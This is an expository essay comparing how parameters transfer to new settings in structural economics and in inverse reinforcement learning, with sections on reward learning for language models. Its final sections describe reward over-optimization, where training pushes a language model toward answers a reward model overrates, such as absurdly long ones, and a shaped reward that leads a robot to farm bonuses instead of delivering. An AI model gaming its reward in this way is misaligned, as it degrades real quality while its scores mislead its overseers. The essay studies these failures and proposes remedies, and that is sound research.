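Suppose a worker takes home $30,000 a year and her true elasticity is 0.5. We assume that being richer doesn't in itself make her want to work less. If her pay changes by a fraction x and she keeps her old hours, she loses roughly

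½ × 0.5 × x²

of her earnings, compared with choosing the best hours. If finding a job with different hours costs her $300, she will respond to a large pay rise but not to a small one:

| Rise in pay after tax | Best increase in hours | Yearly gain from changing hours | What she does | Elasticity a researcher measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | $74 | Keeps her old hours | 0 |
| 40% | 18% | $1,130 | Changes job | 0.5 |

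In 2012, Chetty used this reasoning to calculate which true elasticities are consistent with each measured one. If the worker was working her ideal hours before the 10% rise and would tolerate a loss of 1% of her earnings, her failure to respond is consistent with any elasticity up to about 2. He found that, for most of the tax changes economists had used to measure the response of hours, ignoring the change would have cost workers less than 1% of their earnings. Small frictions could therefore explain much of the disagreement. After allowing for them, he estimated an elasticity of 0.33 for the hours of people in work, excluding the effect of being richer.

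A government planning a small tax cut might reasonably use the zero from the first row of the table, at least for the short run, because the worker will ignore the cut. For a large cut, it would need the second figure. In this example, the measured response varies even though the worker's taste for leisure stays the same.

Michael Keane and Richard Rogerson suggested that some estimates also leave out the skills young people gain at work, which raise their later pay. Because this year's wage is only part of their reward, a 10% pay rise increases the total reward by less than 10%. A researcher who looks only at wages will therefore underestimate how willing young people are to work more for a larger reward.

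### Changes in monetary policy

The Lucas critique implies that equations based on people's past behaviour should become unstable when a central bank changes its policy, and many economists expected models based on preferences to be more stable. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) tested this expectation in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*. An earlier version, *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999), describes tests on American data from 1966 to 1997.

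Their forward-looking model derives its equations from the choices of people and firms planning ahead:

π_t = E_t π_{t+1} + b₀ + b₁y_t

y_t = E_t y_{t+1} + c₀ + c₁(r_t − E_t π_{t+1}).

Here π is inflation, y is how far output is above its normal level, r is the interest rate, and E_t is an expectation formed at time t. The parameter c₁ reflects how willing people are to postpone spending when saving pays more. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend only on past inflation, output and interest rates. A third model adds persistent shocks to the forward-looking equations.

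The tests looked for breaks after the third quarter of 1979, when Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve changed how it controlled interest rates, after the third quarter of 1982, when it went back to its earlier methods, and after the second quarter of 1987, around Alan Greenspan's appointment. The table gives p-values, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference between periods if the parameters had stayed the same:

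| Model | 1966–79 against 1979–82 | 1966–79 against 1979–87 | 1966–79 against 1979–97 | All three breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

The forward-looking models therefore did worse on the problem they were meant to solve. But the tests do not show that people became more or less willing to postpone spending. In the simple forward-looking model, the instability came entirely from the constants b₀ and c₀. The model also fitted so badly that its inflation predictions were negatively correlated with actual inflation in both periods, so a change in the other parameters would have been hard to detect.

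The backward-looking model also failed some tests. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date instead of choosing dates in advance, they found a break in its equations for inflation and output in 1983, with a p-value of about 0.02. When they also tested the equation for the Federal Reserve's behaviour, all three models were clearly unstable. *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Sergi's history of the dispute, describes a further objection by Thomas Lubik and Paolo Surico, who argued that the usual tests are unreliable if the size of the shocks changes along with policy. After allowing for this, they found that models without a basis in individual choice were unstable, as Lucas had predicted.

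### Parameters that drift with inflation

Central banks now often use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of the whole economy from the decisions of households and firms. Many of these models assume a firm has a fixed chance each quarter of being able to reset its price. If the chance is 25%, prices last a year on average.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, let this chance vary over time when they estimated such a model on 184 quarters of American data. Prices lasted a long time in the late 1950s, changed more often as inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and lasted longer again as inflation fell. A likely explanation is that firms choose when to change their prices and do so more often when costs are rising quickly. The cost of changing a price may have been stable, but the model leaves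 it out. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise and that some of the drift may instead be a change in the size of the shocks.

They also show how an omission can distort an estimate of patience. In their artificial economy, people work when young and live off their savings when old. They value consumption in old age at a fraction β of consumption in youth. A researcher wrongly assumes that everyone lives for ever. If the population is constant and capital earns a share a of national income, she will estimate

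β̂ = β(1 − a) / [a(1 + β)].

With β at 0.5 and a at one third, her estimate is 0.67. If birth rates change, the estimate changes too, although nobody has become more or less patient.

The estimated preferences in a model of one typical household can also change with policy, because they average over people who differ. Suppose half of all hours come from workers with an elasticity of 0.2 and half from workers with an elasticity of 0.8, so the average is 0.5. If a new tax halves the second group's hours, the average falls to 0.4. Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide, whose work Sergi discusses, found that a typical household's estimated preferences can shift in this way.

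Such instability harms only the predictions that depend on the unstable parameter. How often firms change their prices matters a great deal to a central bank deciding how quickly to bring down inflation, but very little to a government asking how a permanent tax cut will affect hours of work over twenty years. Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi found that some parameters of a DSGE model shift with policy, but that the shifts hardly affected its ranking of policies. Samuel Hurtado, however, estimated a well-known DSGE model on the data available in the 1970s and concluded that it would not have given policymakers much better advice than the equations Lucas criticized.

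### Moving a model to new data

A model with slightly unstable parameters may still predict better than its rivals. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared economic models with machine-learning methods that assume almost nothing about preferences, using data on 44 groups of people from 14 papers. Each person had stated the sure amount of money she valued as much as a lottery with two possible prizes.

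The economic models included expected utility, in which an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, and cumulative prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities. The machine-learning methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on similar lotteries in the data.

When Andrews and colleagues estimated the methods on some observations from a group of people and tested them on others from the same group, both machine-learning methods predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's errors were only 6% larger than the random forest's, while expected utility's were 21% larger. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that machine learning can now also outperform classic economic models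 in predicting the results of bargaining and people's future jobs and wages.

The researchers then estimated each method on one group and used it to predict another. They divided each method's error by the smallest error any method achieved when fitted to the second group. A ratio of 1 means using the first group's data lost no accuracy. The middle 90% of ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest was often nearly as good as prospect theory, but its worst errors were much larger.

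An example from the paper shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and a second lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, at $11. A decision tree fitted only to the first lottery predicts $3 for every lottery, including the second, which can't pay less than $10. Expected utility, fitted to the same valuation, predicts just under $11 for the second lottery.

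The economic models had no such advantage when only the people changed. Across 30 groups from different countries that had faced nearly identical lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. The random forest did worst when the lotteries in the group it was estimated on all offered the same pair of prizes, so it could not learn how people respond to larger or smaller prizes. Estimating the methods on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap between them.

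This favours the structural approach in the case most relevant to policy, because a new policy usually gives the same people different options. But the lotteries were simple, and the researchers used the machine-learning methods with their standard settings. The ranges are also valid forecasts only if each new group resembles a random draw from the same population of groups. Andrews and colleagues point out that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to meet this condition. To forecast a model's error for a new policy, a researcher would need a record of many earlier reforms, each with a prediction made from pre-reform data and the actual result.

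## When an inferred reward carries over to a new environment

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they train a machine on a person's demonstrations and then use it somewhere new. In imitation learning, the machine copies what the demonstrator does in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and then computes the behaviour with the highest total score. Suppose a robot learns to deliver parcels by watching a courier who crosses the river by a certain bridge. If the bridge closes, a robot that copies the courier will still head for it, while one that has correctly inferred her reward function can take the ferry instead.

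Inferring a reward corresponds to structural estimation, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give that as another name for it in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) argue, as structural economists do, that knowing how investors trade today is not enough to predict the effect of a tax on trading, because the effect depends on their preferences. This does not hold in general, because the way investors responded to past changes in brokers' fees may be enough to predict their response to the tax.

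Imitation corresponds less closely to reduced-form research, because an imitation learner is often trained on behaviour under only one set of rules. It copies something more like the decision rules that Lucas criticized.

The two fields also use their estimates differently, since an economist usually predicts what other people will do, while a machine usually acts on the inferred reward itself. If an economist overestimates the stigma of a benefit, her forecast is wrong, but women still make the choices that suit them. A robot with the wrong reward will pursue whatever that reward overvalues. However, a robot need not repeat the demonstrator's mistakes. If the courier takes a wrong turning one day in ten, an economist forecasting traffic has to predict the wrong turnings, while the robot's owner wants the robot to avoid them. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement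 Learning*, point out that an inferred reward can be useful for imitation even if it differs from what the demonstrator wants. It has to match her wishes only if the aim is to learn her preferences.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Later researchers credit them with the idea that a reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. That idea is plausible for the demonstrator's true reward, but a machine has only an inferred reward, and Ng and Russell already knew that many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

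### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour, called potential shaping. We choose any number φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) − φ(s),

where β is the discount factor and P is the transition law. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it again. Over a whole journey, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no action can affect.

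Suppose the courier gets 10 for delivering a parcel, the ferry costs 2, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. We give the bridge a potential of 20 and every other state a potential of zero:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for the bridge | 0 | 18 |
| Crossing the bridge and delivering | 10 | −10 |
| Boarding the ferry | −2 | −2 |
| Crossing by ferry and delivering | 10 | 10 |
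| Total value of going by bridge | 9 | 9 |
| Total value of going by ferry | 7 | 7 |

The courier will behave in the same way with either reward, so a robot cannot tell from watching her which one is hers. Now suppose the bridge closes, and a robot that heads for it ends up back at the depot. With the true reward, the robot takes the ferry. With the shaped reward, it collects 18 each time it drives up to the barrier and never has to cross the bridge and lose the bonus again. Doing this for ever is worth 180, so it never delivers the parcel. (Our two bakers differ by potential shaping too, with a potential of −10 for an open bakery and zero for a closed one.)

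The shaped reward fails because it gives the bonus for heading for the bridge. If the robot received 18 only on reaching the bridge, it would get nothing at the barrier and would take the ferry. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of shaping, which depends on the state actually reached, is harmless under every transition law. But if the bridge never closes during the demonstrations, they contain no evidence about whether a bonus is for heading for the bridge or for reaching it.

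### What demonstrations in one place leave open

Skalse and Abate analyse three standard models of a demonstrator. In the first, she always takes the best action. In the Boltzmann model, she takes better actions more often, with logit probabilities, and values the future as if she will make no more mistakes. In the maximum causal entropy model, she also values being unpredictable, which gives the same choice probabilities as economists' dynamic logit model. Skalse and Abate assume that the machine is given the right model of the demonstrator and unlimited demonstrations.

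If the machine stays in the same environment, the reward inferred with either of the noisy models ranks every possible way of behaving as the true reward does. If the demonstrator is always optimal, the machine learns which behaviour is best there but generally not how to rank the rest, because the demonstrations never include a choice between two bad options.

The guarantee no longer holds if the new transition law differs from the old one in even a single state. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rewards rank all behaviours in the same order, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. They prove that, whatever the demonstrator's true reward, the distances between rewards that fit her behaviour cover this whole scale in the new environment.

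They illustrate this with a robot that moves around a grid. On a slippery floor, a robot that steers right has equal chances of landing straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. On a dry floor, it always goes straight. The table gives two rewards that a robot could not distinguish on the slippery floor. (The numbers are ours, and the rewards for moving left are the same with the signs reversed.)

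| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Landing straight to the right | 1 | −1 |
| Landing diagonally to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Average for steering right, slippery floor | 1 | 1 |
| Average for steering right, dry floor | 1 | −1 |

A robot that learned on the slippery floor could therefore go right or left on the dry one, and both would be consistent with everything it had seen.

The theorem describes what the data cannot rule out in the worst case. It does not imply that algorithms usually pick a reward as odd as B. The worst case can also require very large rewards. If the robot slipped only 1% of the time, reward B would have to give 199 for a diagonal landing to produce the same average. A designer who could rule out rewards above 2 would know that going straight to the right is worth at least 0.99.

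Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a machine that uses a different discount factor from the demonstrator's. Suppose we add 95 to the reward for one step and subtract 100 from the reward for the next. At a discount factor of 0.95, the two changes cancel out. At 0.9, they add 5 in total. If we make both changes a thousand times larger, they add 5,000 and can outweigh everything else.

### When the machine misjudges the demonstrator

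The machine has to assume something about how the demonstrator makes decisions, and a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward even if the environment never changes. Skalse and Abate show that a machine using the Boltzmann model will still rank behaviours correctly if it only misjudges how noisy the courier is. A machine using that model will still find the best behaviour if she takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. But if the machine assumes she never makes mistakes, they find no departure from that assumption that is guaranteed to be harmless.

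Errors about patience are more serious. Suppose a patient chooses a massage worth 60 to him today over exercises that will bring relief worth 100 next month. If his discount factor is 0.5 per month, the exercises are worth only 50 to him now, so the massage is the better choice. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that he values the relief at less than 67. If a new drug could bring the same relief today, the machine would choose a treatment worth 70 instead, although the drug would be worth 100 to him.

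Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition law can, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are impatient about short delays and more patient about long ones. None of the three standard models allows for this.

A machine cannot learn both a demonstrator's reward and how rational she is from her behaviour alone, because someone who maximizes a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimizes its opposite. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a machine cannot reliably solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour.

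### Learning from two environments

A machine can rule out many false rewards by watching people with the same reward in different environments. For example, a second courier might work in a town where the bridge is open on only one attempt in ten. She would take the ferry under the true reward from our example but keep heading for the bridge under the shaped one, so a machine that watches both couriers can reject the shaped reward.

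Rolland and colleagues work out when two demonstrators are enough. They start from a result that Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021. If a noisy demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability p(a | s), her reward must be

r(s, a) = λ log p(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ measures how noisy she is and v(s) can be any number for each state. This is the economists' formula for payoffs in different notation, and again it leaves one number per state undetermined.

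A second demonstrator with the same reward gives a second equation of this form, with her own choice probabilities, transition law and values of v. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives one equation for every combination of state and action. With S states, these equations have 2S unknowns. Demonstrations cannot identify a constant added to every reward, so at most 2S − 1 of the equations can be independent. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two demonstrators determine the reward, up to that constant, if and only if exactly 2S − 1 of the equations are independent. This rank condition depends only on the transition laws and discount factors, so a researcher can check it before collecting any demonstrations.

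When the condition holds, the inferred reward leads to the best behaviour in any environment where the true reward still applies. But the theorem requires both demonstrators' exact choice probabilities, which would take unlimited data to learn. It also requires λ and both transition laws, although Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test for transition laws estimated with some error.

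The condition always fails if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather. A courier who gets an extra reward of 5 on every rainy day will act just as she would without it, so no number of demonstrators can reveal the bonus. Economic models contain many such variables, including demand and productivity.

A machine that ignores the 5 will still choose the right route. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular new environment, which is that watching a third demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They checked it in a 400-state model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates. Determining the reward would take 799 independent equations, and two economies with slightly different volatility supplied only 552. Yet every reward that fitted both economies gave the right investment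 decisions in a third, far more volatile one. Kalouptsidi and colleagues similarly found that a researcher can often predict how firms will respond to more volatile demand without knowing all the firms' costs.

A researcher can also restrict the reward to a formula. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its output, its remaining capital and its investment, the firm's behaviour in the two economies determined all three weights. As with an economist's utility function, the accuracy of the result depends on how well the formula describes the true reward.

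### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition can be just barely satisfied. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe an example with two states, a good one and a bad one, and two demonstrators whose actions have almost no influence on which state comes next. Both demonstrators therefore act nearly at random, and the opposite of the true reward explains their behaviour almost perfectly. A learner given the exact choice probabilities could still find the true reward, but with a realistic number of demonstrations it may settle on the opposite one. It would then do badly in an environment where its actions determine which state it reaches.

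They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. For each transition law, the reward changes that leave behaviour the same form a flat surface, like a plane but usually with more dimensions. With demonstrators under two transition laws, the only changes that cannot be ruled out are those on both surfaces. If the surfaces are nearly parallel, many changes lie close to both, so small errors in the data can lead to a very different inferred reward. The angle θ is the second principal angle between the surfaces, and it is zero when the rank condition fails.

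Suppose both demonstrators fall short of the best possible total by at most e if we judge them by the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a machine that acts on this reward in any new environment will then lose at most

e / [c sin²(θ/2)]

of the true reward, where c depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes this bound about 90 times larger. The number of demonstrations in their guarantee grows with 1/e², so restoring the original bound would take roughly 8,000 times as many.

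The result requires the demonstrators to be noisy enough to try every action and to visit every state regularly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that c tends to be very small, so the guarantee requires many demonstrations. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and fewer demonstrations may be enough in practice.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one demonstrator works approximately in environments similar enough to hers. They limit the size of the reward and let it depend only on the state and the action, so a small change in the transition law can do only limited harm. Skalse and Abate find no guarantee, however small the change, because they allow rewards of any size that depend on where the machine lands, like the 199 for a diagonal step.

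Sometimes a designer can collect demonstrations in only one environment but already knows the other environment where the machine will work. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve the equations for the two environments together, instead of estimating a reward in one and then using it in the other. This makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the first environment, but it cannot supply information that the demonstrations lack. They also derive error bounds for limited data.

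### Choosing where to watch

Changing the environment is often easier than getting a demonstration. A robotics laboratory can quickly make an object heavier or a surface more slippery, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use an algorithm that chooses the environments from a fixed list. It first tries each in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then selects the environments where a demonstration is likely to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward.

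They prove that, after this first phase, the largest loss in any environment on the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many separate features of the reward the list can reveal, and the number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. With 100 environments and ten such features, the guarantee is about ten times better than the guarantee for trying each environment in turn throughout.

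The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known amount of noise, and that the first phase uses no more than half the demonstrations. How long that phase must be depends on the true reward, so a designer has to guess the length. In an environment outside the list, the machine may make a further error that more demonstrations will not reduce. For example, if the bridge is always open in every listed town, the robot cannot learn how to value heading for a closed bridge.

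An economist could use the same idea to design a trial. If Mexico had offered different payment schedules in different Progresa villages, it could have learned more about how families would respond to an untried schedule.

### When copying is enough

A machine that will work in the same environment as a skilled demonstrator doesn't need to infer her reward. It can copy her actions, which is simpler and requires no theory of how she decides. Copying can also work in a new environment if the best action in each state stays the same. In simulations where rewards transferred perfectly between environments, Villin and colleagues found that imitation did about as well as inferring a reward.

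If couriers have worked in many towns, a robot can also copy how their behaviour varies with local conditions. From towns where the bridge is open on between 10% and 100% of attempts, it can learn when couriers switch to the ferry. It can then act sensibly in a town where the bridge is open on 50% of attempts, just as Marschak's researcher could predict a monopolist's sales from past changes in the tax.

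The robot needs a reward when a change alters which action is best and no demonstrator has faced an equivalent situation. Even then, its designer should check whether the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same action. When the bridge is closed, one reward in our example sends the robot to the ferry and the other sends it to the barrier. A designer who computes the best action under each reward will see that the demonstrations are not enough to choose between them, and can collect more in a town where the bridge sometimes closes.

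## Experiments comparing reward learning with imitation

To test whether an inferred reward carries over to new conditions, researchers usually learn it in one simulated environment, change the environment, and train a new agent there on the same reward. Fu, Luo and Levine ran two early tests of this kind with their method, AIRL, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

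In AIRL, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the machine's, and the machine learns to act so that the classifier can't. The classifier relies on a score for each step from a state s to the next state s′:

g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s).

The inferred reward is g, and the terms in h are meant to absorb any potential-based shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot include a bonus for heading towards a particular bridge.

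In the first test, a point had to get round a wall in a small maze to reach a goal. The way round was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Only the agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents that copied the demonstrations, or were trained on inferred rewards that also depended on actions, took the old path, which was now blocked.

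In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, learned to run. Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs with the damaged body:

| What guided the damaged ant | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| A state-only reward from an earlier method | −43.4 |
| Behaviour copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

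With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. With the earlier method or copied behaviour, it didn't move forward at all. But the AIRL ant had practised with its new body and the copying ant had not, so the gap between them reflects the value of practice as well as the quality of the reward.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower scores when nothing changes between training and testing. Copying scored 1,359 on the healthy ant, while the state-only reward scored 1,089. On another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, the scores were 1,643 and 892. This may be because a reward based only on states cannot penalize effort.

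Later researchers reused these tests, with mixed results for AIRL. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a modified version nearly matched the expert's scores in both tests. *f-IRL* (2020) got a damaged ant to crawl with its own method but "couldn't match the performance reported" for AIRL. *OPIRL* (2021) reports that rival methods fell short of near-optimal behaviour when the maze changed. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infer the reward with one learning algorithm, optimize it with another, and add an ant with legs twice as long to the tests. The second paper presents its results as better than copying. Each of these papers promotes its own method, so its team had less reason to tune AIRL carefully.

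A learned reward can fail even in the environment where it was learned. Researchers often judge a reward by how well the agent trained alongside it performs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that some rewards that pass this check fail when used to train a new agent from scratch. How badly they fail depends on the design of the reward model and the behaviour in its training data.

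### Demonstrations from one environment or from ten

Villin and colleagues compared imitation with reward learning in small random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations and then acted in 1,000 environments it had not seen. The table gives each method's largest loss across these environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The ten training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree in the first results column, while some were much more alike than others in the second.

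| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying designed to withstand changes, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward, ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, algorithm chooses among the ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When all the demonstrations came from one environment, copying did better than inferring a reward. When the environments differed unevenly, even a reward inferred from all ten in turn did barely better than copying from one. Reward learning had a clear advantage in that setting only when the algorithm chose which environments to watch demonstrations in. The method that copied from several environments was also limited because it had to use the same behaviour in all of them. A version that adjusted to each environment might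 have done better, but Villin and colleagues did not test one.

The experiments also used sets of 100 mazes with 49 squares each. An algorithm that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that went through the mazes in turn and saw 100 demonstrations. The first algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that she values all the squares she can reach equally.

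Both experiments used environments small enough for a computer to find the best behaviour exactly, and the demonstrators followed the decision model the algorithm assumed. The results may therefore be better than a designer could expect with real people.

### Three ways to train a language model

Developers of language models face a similar choice. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. Two other methods use preference data, in which people pick the better of two answers. A developer can train the model directly to make the preferred answers more likely, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO). Or she can first estimate a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. To estimate the reward model, developers usually assume that people choose between two answers as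 in the economists' logit model.

The two-stage method looks wasteful because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the data, and the language model adds none when it writes new answers for the reward model to score. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealized conditions the direct and two-stage methods produce the same model.

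In their experiments on writing short summaries, the two-stage method did better. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the results. The two-stage model's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether training used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

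Both models took the same number of training steps, so extra training did not explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of texts used to train the two-stage model hardly helped either. Swamy and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They make a similar point about a maze, where a machine can learn what counts as success from people's preference for routes that reach the goal, but learning the behaviour directly means learning which way to turn in every square. The two-stage method searches fewer possibilities because it is limited to behaviour that is best under some simple reward. By the same reasoning, an economist may need less data to estimate a short utility function than to record what people choose in every situation.

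If this is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where adding the second stage improved results by at most about one percentage point. They then graded full summaries by their overlap with a reference text, so that a perfect judge would have to know the reference and could write it out. Adding the second stage brought no improvement there. Both results fit the explanation, although they come from a single task.

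These experiments did not move a model to a different task. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tianzhe Chu and others, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which concluded that reinforcement learning carries over better than supervised fine-tuning. Its rewards came from checking whether answers were right, so it is weak evidence about rewards that a machine has to infer.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

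A reward model only estimates the quality of an answer, and a language model can be trained too hard against it. At first, the score and the true quality of the answers both rise. Later, the score keeps rising but quality falls, because training has led the language model to answers that the reward model scores too highly. This is called reward over-optimization.

People's judgements are too expensive to collect for every answer, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimized against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure true quality. One method of optimization was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gain in true quality followed the curve

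R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (β is not the discount factor here). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of five answers then improves quality by 0.70 and the best of 147 by 1.00, but the best of 22,000 by only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so this was a genuine forecast. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

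Random errors alone would not make quality fall. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, with quality and noise normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average is then expected to be only 1 above average in quality, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Quality can fall only if the errors have some other pattern. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer answers are usually better may give its highest score to one that is absurdly long.

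*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimize. It finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these models' results well, and that correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimization.

More data helps, but very slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their theory starts from the fact that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. If the answers' qualities are independent and normally distributed, no method can use those comparisons to gain more, on average, than

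√(2 log(1 + 2M))

standard deviations. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third. A similar limit, √(2K), applies to a model whose divergence from the original is at most K. A developer who lets K grow much beyond log M therefore gains little and risks over-optimization.

The assumption of independence is severe, since reward models are useful because they generalise from one answer to others. But the predicted pattern also appeared in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true quality reached grew roughly in line with √log M, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues located each peak from the gold scores, which a developer who relies on people's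 judgements cannot easily do.

### Searching for the best policy

Economists usually use a model to evaluate a few policies that people have proposed for reasons other than the model's predictions. An optimizer instead searches for the option with the highest predicted value, so a few large errors can matter more than the model's average accuracy.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible policies, and a model predicts the benefits of all but ten of them perfectly. It overestimates those ten by 20 each, which is more than the difference in true benefit between any two policies. The average error is only 0.02. An economist who evaluates five policies picked at random has about a 0.5% chance of including a bad prediction, but a computer that searches all 10,000 for the highest predicted benefit will always choose one of the ten.

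Economists take the same risk when they optimize. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan searched for the cheapest pay scheme that would keep Indian teachers at work, and such a search tends to select schemes whose costs the model underestimates. The risk is smaller than with language models because a pay scheme has far fewer features to vary than a written answer.

### Remedies

One remedy is to penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though they warn that other settings might give different results. Stopping early prevents the worst losses, but the developer has to know when to stop.

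Another way to reduce over-optimization is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if they agree. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, but a cautious developer who goes by the lowest score will choose the second. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles, or other pessimistic adjustments, reduced over-optimization. The title of one, by Jacob Eisenstein and others, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. If all three models have learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they will all give an absurdly long answer a high score.

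Researchers have also tried ensembles in inverse reinforcement learning. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) reports that new agents could learn from its rewards in all the original environments except a simulated hopping robot.

Developers can also test reward models on held-out data. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the kinds of reward model that predicted held-out preferences better also picked better summaries. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out errors withstand optimization equally well. Such a test can therefore help a developer choose between reward models, but it does not show how hard she can safely optimize against the one she picks.

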